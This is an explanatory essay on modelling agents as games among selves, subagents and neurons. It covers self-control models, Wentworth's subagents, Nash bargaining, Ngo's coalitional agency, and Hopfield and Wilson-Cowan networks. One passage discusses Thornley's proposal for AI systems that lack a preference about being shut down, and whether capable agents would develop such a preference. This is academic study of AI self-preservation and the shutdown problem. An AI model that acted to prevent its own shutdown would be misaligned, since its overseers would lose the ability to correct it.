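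Such costs also violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of the two a person prefers. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine use this to explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates the axiom. The conflict still reduces to a single maximiser, but she no longer maximises expected utility in the usual sense.

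The model's predictions also depend on how one divides time into periods, because the short-run self cares only about the current one. In *Timing and Self‐Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that even inserting empty periods between decisions can change the result too much. This problem disappears if the short-run self looks slightly ahead.

### Hot, Cold and Ego

*Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a person as three selves. Ego divides a budget between an impulsive self, Hot, and a more sensible one, Cold, who then spend their shares at the same time. Because Hot and Cold share a body, both enjoy everything that either of them buys, but Hot values treats such as chocolate more than Cold does. Ego cares only about how happy the other two are.

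In the numerical example, Hot would spend 70 of every 100 on treats if it controlled all the money, and Cold would spend 40 if it did. The table shows what they buy under three ways of dividing 100 between them. The middle row is approximately what Ego chooses if she gives the two selves equal weight and a unit of treats costs twice as much as a unit of other goods.

| Cold's budget | Cold buys | Hot buys | Total |
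|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 other goods | 70 treats, 10 other goods | 70 treats, 30 other goods |
| 46 | 46 other goods | 54 treats | 54 treats, 46 other goods |
| 80 | 20 treats, 60 other goods | 20 treats | 40 treats, 60 other goods |

In the top row, Hot has enough money to offset whatever Cold does, so the total is exactly what Hot wants. The same is true for Cold in the bottom row. In the middle row, neither can get the total it wants. Cold wants only 40 of treats and Hot buys 54, so Cold buys none. Likewise, Hot wants only 30 of other goods and Cold buys more than that, so Hot buys none. Each self's purchases are more extreme than they would be if it were a dictator, although the total lies between the two dictators' choices.

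Liu and colleagues prove that Ego always picks a division like the middle one. If the total is exactly what Hot wants, a small shift towards other goods leaves Hot almost as well off and makes Cold clearly better off. The same argument works in reverse at Cold's favourite total. The result holds for any weights, as long as Ego cares at least a little about both, and it still holds if Cold shops first and anticipates what Hot will do.

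Ego frustrates both shoppers but gets exactly the total she would have bought herself. As Cold's budget rises from 30 to 60, the total passes through every combination between Hot's favourite and Cold's, and anything outside that range is worse for both. Someone who saw only the total could therefore describe the person as one agent who maximises Ego's weighted average, while someone who saw the separate purchases might wrongly conclude that Hot cares only about treats. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same could happen in a firm, where each division can make two products but specialises in one because of how the chief executive divides the budget.

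### Selves who don't trust each other

Richard Ngo, a researcher who mentors newcomers to AI safety at MATS, says his mentees' recent projects include studying the relationship between a person's past, present and future selves as a "mixed-motive game". One essay written under his guidance, *Agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria*, shows that selves can fail to cooperate even when they all want the same thing. Its example is Dean, who stays up late because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early.

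To see how such a pattern can persist, suppose that a strict routine gives a person 1 every day and a better one would give 2. Each self believes that if any self leaves the strict routine, all later selves will choose something worth 0. With δ at 0.9, staying is worth 10 in total and leaving is worth 2, so no self leaves. The selves share a single objective but remain far below its maximum, like the forgetful person who chose left twice. According to the essay, equilibria of this kind have a weakness, because if one self did leave, the next would have no good reason to punish it by choosing something worth 0.

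The essay conjectures that a shared identity could remedy the problem. For example, a recovering alcoholic may stay sober because sobriety has become part of who she is, without working out how each future self would react to a drink.

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) gives later selves a better reason to react to a lapse. People remember what they did more reliably than why they did it, so they judge their willpower by their past behaviour. A lapse therefore weakens later restraint, which gives the present self a reason not to give in. Imperfect memory here helps selves with different wishes keep to a rule, whereas the driver's forgetting only harmed him.

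*Variance strikes back* (2025) defines an equilibrium for interactions among people whose preferences change over time. In this equilibrium, no person gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and no self of any person gains by changing its choice while that person's later selves keep theirs.

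## A committee of goals that must agree

In a committee, an agent's parts decide together and any one of them can block a change, whereas a person's successive selves can each undo what an earlier self planned. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth used such a committee to describe agents that have no complete ranking of what they want.

His example is someone choosing between pizzas. She would give up plain cheese for pepperoni, mushroom or both, and she would give up either topping alone for both. But she won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Her preferences are *incomplete* because she doesn't rank these two pizzas. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent person would be willing to swap them for free.

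The usual argument for describing an agent as a maximiser is that any other agent can be exploited. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each trade and end up with what she started with, but poorer. This *money pump* works on cyclic preferences, but the pizza eater's preferences are not cyclic.

The pizza eater behaves like a committee of two, in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushroom, and either can veto a trade. Cheese is worth (0, 0) to them, pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). A similar committee exists for any finite set of options, provided that the preferences contain no cycles. It can have one member for each possible list of the options that puts better ones after worse ones, with each member ranking the options by their own list. If the agent doesn't rank two options, some lists put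 one first and some the other, so the members all agree exactly where the agent has a preference. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two in her case.

Wentworth wanted the model mainly for systems whose choices depend on their history, such as markets. Nate Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, describes a market in which Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Suppose Alice's utility is ln p + ½ ln m for p peppers and m mushrooms, and Bob's is ½ ln p + ln m. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she will sell 10,000 mushrooms for 60,000 peppers. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he will refuse the same offer. In both cases a mushroom costs 3 peppers before the offer, so we can't predict the market's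 choice from the price without knowing who became rich. The market can't choose between distributions of wealth either, because whoever would lose from a transfer won't agree to it.

### What the unanimity rule does

One reader of the essay worked through several examples and concluded that its explanation depended entirely on unanimity, and that the subagents added nothing. Wentworth largely agreed. A committee that decides by majority can easily have cyclic preferences. For example, if its three members rank three pizzas A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. If any voting rule is allowed, a committee can reproduce almost any pattern of choices, so we can predict very little about an agent from knowing only that it is made of subagents.

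Wentworth also suggested that the argument gives a theoretical basis for thinking that people contain many negotiating subagents, and he would bet that a complete brain scan would reveal several optimisers rather than one. The construction doesn't support that bet, because its lists describe which trades a person accepts, and nothing in the brain need correspond to them. Someone may also leave two options unranked because she knows too little about them or hasn't had time to think.

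Wentworth left uncertainty as an open problem. For gambles with known probabilities, however, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had a solution by 2004. They kept the other axioms of expected utility theory and dropped completeness. They proved that there is then a set U of utility functions such that the agent finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q exactly when

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

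So this agent also behaves like a committee with vetoes, in which each member maximises expected utility. But the members must agree about the probabilities, and people who bargain often disagree about them.

### John and David order a pizza

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he credits Soares with persuading him that a committee with vetoes wastes opportunities, and that its members can do better by signing a contract in advance. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a pizza they have to share.

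| Worth to | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

From time to time someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with a random other one, and either of them can veto the change. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and are offered only anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and are offered only pepperoni. With vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If both promise to give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy and pepperoni instead, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

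If the second situation arises on three evenings out of four, the same contract would leave David 0.25 worse off, because he would give up his veto too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with probability ⅓, the pair eat anchovy as often as before, and they eat pepperoni as often as they used to eat mushroom. Both then gain 0.25.

The trick works whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. They show that a utility function describes any preferences without such a gap, as long as the agent need not trade one option for another of equal utility. By that standard, the original pizza eater was already a utility maximiser, with a utility of 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping alone and 2 for both. Her preferences would be strongly incomplete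 if, for example, she also refused to trade mushroom for pepperoni plus a dollar.

For markets, Soares makes the argument with two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each offer harms one of them, so a market with vetoes rejects both. But if Alice and Bob accept both offers and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than before.

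Wentworth and Lorell infer that if a real market doesn't behave like a single agent, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. This assumes that the contracts bring in more than they cost to arrange and enforce. The argument also requires that the members have the same expectations about future offers, and that they are far-sighted when they sign the contract, even though they trade without looking ahead. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is odd, but note that it would make sense if a designer or evolution had set the preferences beforehand. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up gains, and the argument about contracts doesn't change this for parts that can't negotiate, such as a pancreas and a thalamus.

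### Two members, three options and a coin

A smaller case shows what members can lose through vetoes. Two members choose among options worth (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and they currently have (1, 1). Each of the other options would leave one member with nothing, so that member vetoes it. If they tossed a coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4), each would get 2 on average instead of 1, so both would vote for the toss.

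No agent that maximises a weighted average of the two payoffs would choose (1, 1). If the first member has weight w and the second 1 − w, the three options score 4w, 4(1 − w) and 1. At least one of the weights is ½ or more, so one of the first two options always scores at least 2. (1, 1) is Pareto-efficient among the three options, but not if the members can toss a coin to choose between the other two.

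In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum is the only utility function a group can have. He assumed that

- each member's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility,
- the group's preferences satisfy them too, and
- if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility is then a constant plus Σ wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is member i's utility and wᵢ is its weight. The last assumption makes the group's expected utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. All these expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the group's must be a linear function of the members'. If the group also prefers one gamble to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

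Harsanyi assumed that the group is an expected-utility maximiser, so his theorem can't show that it must become one. A simpler geometric fact comes closer to showing this. Once gambles are available, every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. But other outcomes may maximise the same sum. The coin toss maximises the sum only when the weights are equal, and then (4, 0) and (0, 4) maximise it too. A group with this utility function would have no reason to toss the coin instead of giving everything to the first member.

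The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose the first member thinks rain is 90% likely and the second thinks it is 10% likely. They can agree on (4, 0) if it rains and (0, 4) if it doesn't, and each will expect 3.6. An agent with fixed weights never strictly prefers this arrangement, because it would favour the same member whatever the weather. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has shown that efficient agreements between parties with different beliefs have this form in general, and give more weight over time to whoever predicts better.

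### Living with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. He had proposed building AI systems that lack a preference about when people shut them down, so that they would not use resources to prevent shutdown. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable system would tend to develop such a preference.

Thornley replied that they had considered only one way to choose, in which the agent looks one trade ahead and refuses anything a member ranks lower. Under his *Caprice Rule*, the agent doesn't make a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something better for one member and no worse for any. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows it can trade this for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. The committee with vetoes keeps the mushroom, but an agent that follows the Caprice Rule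 trades it for anchovy and may then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni.

If an agent doesn't foresee the second trade, it may end up with mushroom. But Thornley argued that such an agent doesn't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Only a designer who foresaw the second trade would have a reason to change them.

Sami Petersen (2023) formalized this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His rule lets an agent follow any plan unless an alternative available now or earlier beats it. He proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. If the agent uses backward induction, working out its last choices first, this holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

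The rule requires the agent to remember what it turned down. If it has traded pepperoni for anchovy, it must not then trade anchovy for mushroom. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to refuse the second trade, because pepperoni is no longer available and mushroom isn't worse than any remaining option. Thornley answers that the earlier plan only breaks a tie, so the agent never acts against a preference. Gustafsson's objection matters if rationality depends only on the options still open, but someone could still build an agent that remembers its plan and so avoids the loss.

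Wentworth raised a different difficulty: real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley answered by treating each course of action as a gamble, but this requires a rule for when one gamble is worse than another. Suppose you can't rank being an accountant against being a musician, even if one of them pays a dollar more. The first gamble makes you an accountant on heads and a musician on tails, with the extra dollar either way. The second makes you a musician on heads and an accountant on tails, without the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that differ on this case. One requires you to prefer the first gamble, because it gives the same chance of each career, plus a dollar. The other permits you not to, because however the coin lands, you don't rank the second gamble's outcome below the first's. A committee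 of expected-utility maximisers would unanimously choose the first gamble.

Petersen argues that an agent that follows his rule doesn't end up with complete preferences. He compares it to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. According to Petersen, as long as the agent knows what options may arise, its choices never fill the gaps in its preferences. If unexpected options appear, some gaps may close, but at least one option from each group of mutually comparable options stays open to arbitrary choice. In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the start. He argued that after choosing a plan, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences, and that its actions are what matter for the shutdown problem.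 Petersen answered that the same agent might choose differently if offered the same options again, so an observer who inferred a preference from its first choice could make false predictions.

The two sides of this dispute have shown different things. Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not waste anything, so the waste comes from the veto rule. Wentworth and Lorell have shown that members with separate interests gain by replacing that rule. In the coin example, Petersen's rule excludes (1, 1) once the toss is available, but it allows (4, 0), (0, 4) and the toss. A single agent with a gap doesn't mind which of these it gets, but two members do, because an arbitrary choice may leave one of them with nothing. They therefore have a reason to bargain.

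### Multiplying instead of adding

John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Say that the members get nothing if they fail to agree. If they choose (4, 0) with probability q and (0, 4) otherwise, the product of their expected payoffs is

4q × 4(1 − q) = 16q(1 − q).

The product is 4 for a fair coin, 1 for (1, 1), and 0 if either member is certain to get everything. So the committee strictly prefers the coin toss to every outcome it could have for certain. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* attributes this preference to the multiplication, since a weighted sum changes at a constant rate as q rises and is always highest at one end.

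The result depends on what each member would get without an agreement. If the first would get 1 and the second still nothing, the product is highest at q = ⅝, where their expected payoffs are 2.5 and 1.5.

Such a committee violates the independence axiom, as the person with rising costs of self-control did. It prefers (1, 1), which scores 1, to (4, 0), which scores 0. But its preference reverses if each option is received only with probability ½ and the committee gets (0, 4) otherwise. The gamble with (1, 1) has expected payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5 and scores 1.25, while the gamble with (4, 0) has expected payoffs of 2 and 2 and scores 4.

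Scott Garrabrant accepts this consequence in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022), where he rejects the independence axiom and proposes a weaker standard of rationality that ordinary expected-utility maximisers also meet. He argues that rational agents should be able to commit themselves to values such as fairness, on the basis of an agreement they made or would have made. In the coin example, the committee can act only if it keeps to what it agreed before the coin landed. If the coin lands heads, the second member gets nothing. A committee that applied the product rule afresh would then score (4, 0) at 0 and another toss at 4, so it would toss for ever.

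Critics have replied that one can describe the same committee without giving up the axiom if outcomes include the result of the toss. "The first member wins after heads" then has a high utility and "the first member wins after tails" a low one. This works, but any decision rule passes a test of this kind if outcomes are described in enough detail, and Nardo made a similar point about the two cousins. One also has to rewrite the utilities for each new agreement. Other critics appeal to Harsanyi and say that only a weighted sum should count as a group's preferences. But Harsanyi assumed that the group obeys the independence axiom, and Garrabrant denies this.

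The committee does have a single objective in one sense, because the product is the same function whatever the options are. An observer who mistook it for a weighted sum would mispredict the committee's choices when the options changed. Suppose the second member's favourite option becomes worth 8 to him instead of 4. The committee still tosses a fair coin, which now gives the first member 2 and the second 4. An observer who assumed equal weights, which fit the first toss, would now expect the committee to give everything to the second member. To fit the second toss, the first member's weight has to be twice the second's.

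### Agreements that members want to keep

Ngo wants to explain whole minds as coalitions. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) treats an agent's goals as subagents that know their situation and look after their own interests. They bargain with each other and with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. Early goals can therefore keep their influence as the agent becomes more intelligent, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

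In 2025 Ngo developed this into a criticism of weighted sums. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. If they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum, it either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to how the cake is divided, in which case the smallest bribe could sway it. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out. They also have to ask each other how much they value things, and either might lie. Ngo concludes that they should agree on an *incentive-compatible* procedure, one that each of them does best by following. He also thinks it is easier to bargain over a procedure than over what to do in every possible situation.

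His best-known example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. Even this method only partly prevents strategic behavior. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, and Alice likes both equally while Bob likes only chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets about three quarters of the cake by her own measure, instead of the half she would get from an equal cut.

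For a whole mind, Ngo suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values. He favours a *random ballot*, which draws one vote at random and carries out that choice, so no voter has a reason to misstate a favourite. Ngo expects pairs of voters to move their votes to a compromise, but the incentive to vote for one's favourite makes that difficult. Suppose an option worth (3, 3) is added to the earlier (4, 0) and (0, 4). If both members vote for the compromise, each gets 3. If only the first votes for his favourite instead, he gets 3.5 on average and the second gets 1.5. If both vote for their favourites, each gets 2 on average. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they can keep to the compromise only if their agreement is binding.

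Ngo recognises that binding agreements are a problem, because later versions of an agent may come under great pressure to break promises that earlier, less informed versions made. He hopes that self-trust will help, since an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. The people in Bénabou and Tirole's model use the same kind of reasoning to keep to personal rules, and after a lapse it may fail for Ngo's agent as it can for them.

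### Can goals negotiate?

One critic thought Ngo had been unfair to weighted sums. Suppose Alice and Bob share a budget of 4 a day for cakes. Each day a cake costs 1 for one of them and 2 for the other, and each is equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the budget evenly, each averages 1.5 cakes a day. An agent that maximises the total number of cakes spends the whole budget on whoever has the lower price that day, and each averages 2. Ngo accepted the calculation but replied that such a deal encourages both to lie about the costs, and that anyone who learns the other will get all the cake from now on has a reason to leave. So the disagreement is mainly about how much the members know and whether they can enforce the deal.

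Tsvi Benson-Tilsen questions whether goals can make deals. *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* (Benson-Tilsen, 2023) examines the argument that a powerful mind must be a growing coalition. According to that argument, a mind needs new understanding, which brings new goals, and the old goals admit the new ones in exchange for what the new ones know. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise, and here the premise is that goals behave like little people who can negotiate, enforce agreements and threaten to take over.

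He argues that if the new goals are agents, the old goals can also use whatever method the new ones used to gain their understanding, so they have no reason to give up control in return for it. If the new goals aren't agents, they can't trade. Humans do depend on one another's ideas, but he attributes this to the fixed size of the human skull, which makes creating new people the main way to get strong new ideas. His argument about agents seems too quick, since acquiring someone else's knowledge can take more resources than trading for it. His argument about non-agents is harder to answer. Ngo himself finds it less plausible that subagents understand their situation at lower levels of the mind, and a goal that doesn't understand its situation can hardly bargain over it.

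Coalitions may also be unstable. Another critic argued that the members could choose a leader at random, which would make the group an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answered that this is far from efficient. A random leader who cares only about himself gives the members 2 each on average, while the compromise would give them 3 each. But the members could instead appoint a leader who maximises the sum of their payoffs, and this leader would also choose the compromise. The members therefore need a coalition to protect them against a leader who later changes the weights.

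The same critic used the Portuguese man o' war to illustrate where tight cooperation leads. It looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, some of which keep it afloat while others sting prey, digest or reproduce. None of them can survive alone. They cannot leave and would gain nothing by breaking an agreement, so one can predict what the colony will do without considering its members' individual goals.

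## Neurons as players, in a running network and in training

Neurons, like the organisms in a man o' war, can't leave the whole they belong to. They can't bargain either, since a neuron only responds to the signals it receives. One can still describe a network of them as a game, in two ways. While the network is running, its connections are fixed and each neuron's choice is its level of activity. During training, each neuron's choice is the strength of its connections. The two games have different payoffs, so an equilibrium in one need not be an equilibrium in the other.

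### One energy for the whole network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that recalls a memory by settling into it. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1), and every connection has the same strength in both directions. A unit multiplies each neighbour's state by the strength of the connection and adds up the results. It turns on if the total is positive, turns off if it is negative, and otherwise stays as it is. Hopfield gave the whole network an *energy*. Without signals from outside, it is

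E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection with unit j, and the sum counts each pair once.

Suppose three units store the pattern (on, on, off). The connection between the first two is +1, because they match in the pattern, and each one's connection to the third is −1. If the network starts at (on, off, off), the second unit's total is 2, so it turns on, which completes the pattern and lowers E from 1 to −3.

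Each unit can also have its own energy, equal to minus its state times its total. When the second unit turns on, its own energy falls from 2 to −2, the same drop of 4 as in E. With symmetric connections, a unit that switches always changes its own energy and E by the same amount. The units therefore play a potential game, in which E takes the place of Rosenthal's driving times and the equilibria are the low points of E.

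The network can also get stuck in the wrong memory, as the hunters did when they both trapped hares. The reverse pattern, (off, off, on), has an energy of −3 too. If an outside signal of strength 0.5 pushes each unit towards the original pattern, that pattern's energy falls to −4.5 and the reverse pattern's rises to −1.5. But a network that starts in the reverse pattern stays there, because the other units hold each unit in place with a strength of 2, which outweighs the signal's 0.5.

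Real neurons can be more or less active. Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, describe each neuron by a firing rate xᵢ between 0 and 1, which changes at the speed

−xᵢ + φ(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + uᵢ).

Here Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, uᵢ is the signal from outside, and φ turns a neuron's total input into the rate it drifts towards. If the connections are symmetric, the network lowers the energy

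E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − Σᵢ uᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ ∫₀^{xᵢ} φ⁻¹(s) ds.

The last term penalizes activity. In the examples below, φ leaves inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest to that range, so the penalty for each neuron is xᵢ²/2.

### A copier and an opposer

Connections in the brain are not symmetric. According to Dale's law, a neuron either excites all the neurons it sends signals to or inhibits all of them. So when an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron send signals to each other, the two connections have opposite signs. A weighted potential can make up for connections of unequal strength, but not for opposite signs, because multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change a connection's sign.

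Two on-off units are enough to show what goes wrong. One unit copies the other, which always does the opposite of the copier.

| Copier | Opposer | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | opposer turns off |
| on | off | copier turns off |
| off | off | opposer turns on |
| off | on | copier turns on |

After four steps the pair is back where it started. Each change lowers the changing unit's energy by 2 and raises the other's by 2. This is matching pennies, so no function of the two states can fall at every step. Unlike in the stag hunt, the pair goes through the same cycle even if both units update at once, because in each row only one unit would change its state.

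Betteti and colleagues extend the idea of energy to asymmetric networks by giving each neuron its own:

Eᵢ = −½Wᵢᵢxᵢ² − xᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼxⱼ − uᵢxᵢ + ∫₀^{xᵢ} φ⁻¹(s) ds.

Eᵢ includes only the neuron's incoming connections. If the connections are symmetric, Eᵢ contains every term of E that involves xᵢ, so E is again a potential. If they aren't, each neuron still moves in the direction that lowers its own energy, but there may be no single function that they all lower.

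These energies come from the rule that each neuron already follows. Betteti and colleagues note that adding any function of the other neurons' rates to a neuron's energy doesn't change how that neuron behaves. The added function is again the nonstrategic part of a payoff, so the energies don't show which states of the network are better for a neuron.

*The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* (Djehiche and Tembine, 2024) makes a bolder claim of the same kind about a network whose output returns as its next input. It treats each layer as a player and proves that the states in which the network comes to rest are the Nash equilibria of a game. A layer's cost in this game is lowest when it produces exactly the output that its own rule prescribes for the previous layer's output. Such a description can require very little, because any rule can be turned into a game by making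 each part's cost the distance between what it does and what the rule prescribes. The paper also finds that with three or more layers the game need not have a potential. Each layer then affects only the next one around the loop, so the influences in the two directions don't balance, as with the three firms in a circle. Also, a language model usually runs forward once for each piece of text it produces, without repeating the calculation until it comes to rest.

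### A state of rest that is not an equilibrium

One might expect a network to come to rest only where every neuron has the lowest energy it can reach alone. Betteti and colleagues show that this can fail even in the Wilson-Cowan model, which dates from the early 1970s and has just two players, an excitatory population of neurons (E) and an inhibitory one (I). E excites itself with strength w_EE and excites I with strength w_IE. I inhibits itself with strength w_II and inhibits E with strength w_EI. After a change of scale, one function describes both players' incentives:

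(1 − w_EE)x_E²/2w_EI − (1 + w_II)x_I²/2w_IE + x_Ex_I − u_Ex_E/w_EI + u_Ix_I/w_IE.

The excitatory population moves to lower this function and the inhibitory population moves to raise it, so the function can't be a goal they share.

What happens next depends mainly on how strongly the excitatory population excites itself. The table uses these values from one of the paper's simulations: w_EI = 4, w_IE = 2.3, w_II = 0.5, u_E = 1 and u_I = −0.2.

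| w_EE | Behaviour | Is the state of rest a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | settles in one state from any start | yes |
| 1 to 2.5 | spirals into one state | no |
| 2.5 to 4 | oscillates for ever | it never comes to rest |
| above 4 | can stay with both populations fully active | at least against small changes |

Take w_EE = 2. The network comes to rest with the excitatory rate at about 0.30 and the inhibitory rate at about 0.32. If the inhibitory rate stays there, the excitatory population's energy is

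0.30x_E − ½x_E²,

which is about 0.045 at the state of rest, 0 if the population falls silent and −0.20 if it is fully active. The excitatory population has come to rest at its *highest* energy. If its rate rises a little and the inhibitory rate stays the same, it will keep rising. But the inhibitory rate does not stay the same. It rises in response and pushes the excitatory rate back down, so the two spiral in together.

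Neuroscientists call such a network inhibition-stabilised. Sanzeni and colleagues, whom Betteti and colleagues cite, reported in 2020 that the property is widespread in the cortex.

Whether the state of rest is a Nash equilibrium also depends on what we count as a player. Suppose the excitatory population consists of ten neurons, and each receives a connection of strength 0.2 from all ten, including itself. Their average rate behaves just as before. But each neuron now excites itself with a strength of only 0.2, so its own energy is shaped like a bowl, with the state of rest at the bottom. No single neuron can lower its energy by changing alone, although the population could if all ten changed together. The state of rest is therefore a Nash equilibrium if the players are the ten neurons, but not if the population is one player, just as the penalty kicker's two selves were in equilibrium with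 the goalkeeper while she was not.

Betteti and colleagues prove that a larger network has a single state of rest, and reaches it from any start, if self-excitation is weak enough and all neurons lose activity at the same rate. They conjecture that the rates don't need to be equal. To test this, they ran 27,000 simulations for each combination of network size (three to five neurons) and response curve (four kinds), and every simulation settled as predicted.

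A network without a shared energy can still do something useful as a whole, and that function can be one that adding up the incentives of its parts wouldn't reveal. In one of the paper's circuits, two excitatory neurons compete through a single inhibitory neuron. If their inputs are far enough apart, the neuron with the stronger input becomes fully active and the other falls silent. When the inputs are closer, a stack of such circuits can increase the difference from layer to layer. In a simulation with inputs that differed by 0.005, the fourth layer had a clear winner. Someone who described the stack as a device for finding the stronger input would predict its output well, although no neuron's energy contains that comparison.

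### Training as a team game

In training, the units choose weights, which are the strengths of their incoming connections. Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, points out that this makes any neural network a game. Every unit has the same payoff, the network's *loss*, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The standard training method, *backpropagation*, works backwards from the network's output to calculate how a small change in each unit's output would affect the loss. Each unit then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss. The units are therefore a team, like the two taxis, and the loss is their potential.

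Suppose a network has two units in a row. The first multiplies its input by w, and the second multiplies the result by v. If the input is 1 and the desired output is also 1, the loss is

(1 − vw)².

If v and w are both 2, the output is 4 and the loss is 9. Either unit could bring the loss to zero by changing its weight to ½. If both do so at once, the output is ¼ and the loss is about 0.56. Both best responses are then 2 again, so the units alternate between 2 and ½ forever, like the hunters who revised their plans on the same morning. The units can avoid this by taking small steps. If each moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, together they move like a single learner, as in a Markov potential game. This method is called *gradient descent*, and people use it to train networks in practice.

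The equilibria of this game can be poor. If v and w are both 0, changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. This is a Nash equilibrium with a loss of 1, like that of two shoemakers who have each made nothing. But if both weights rise slightly together, the loss falls. Gradient descent finds this improvement from almost any starting point nearby, and only gets stuck if the weights start exactly opposite, such as 0.1 and −0.1, or both at 0. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, use a similar example to argue that a training method should not aim for Nash equilibria as such.

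Balduzzi wanted to explain why methods designed for convex problems work well on networks whose loss isn't convex. In the example, the loss is 0 when both weights are 1 and when both are −1, but 1 at the midpoint. It therefore isn't convex in the two weights together, though it is convex in each weight if we hold the other fixed. In general, when the units' responses are linear and the loss is the squared error, training one unit with the others fixed is an ordinary regression on whatever the others leave unexplained.

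Most networks are nonlinear, and in many of them each unit is a *rectifier*, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Balduzzi treats a rectifier as a player that sits out any round in which it outputs 0, since it then has no effect on the loss and receives no correction. In the other rounds it behaves like a linear unit, so the loss is again convex in its weights.

He then measures each unit's *regret*, which is how much higher the average loss was, over the rounds when the unit was active, than it would have been with the best fixed weights. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent keeps a unit's regret below a bound proportional to 1/√T after T active rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many active rounds. As regret approaches zero, the record of all the weights the units have used approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no unit would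 have done better on average by committing to one fixed choice. Balduzzi argues that because the units share a loss, the network also approaches a *critical point*, where the loss has no downward slope or no well-defined slope.

The result requires weights that stay within fixed limits and a loss that is convex in the network's output. It covers rectifiers and convolutional networks, in which many units share weights and count as one player, much as the two taxis shared a program. It doesn't cover smooth response curves, which many later language models use, and it doesn't show that the critical point is even a local minimum. A unit that never becomes active also has no regret, as Balduzzi acknowledges, so it satisfies the conditions for equilibrium even though it contributes nothing.

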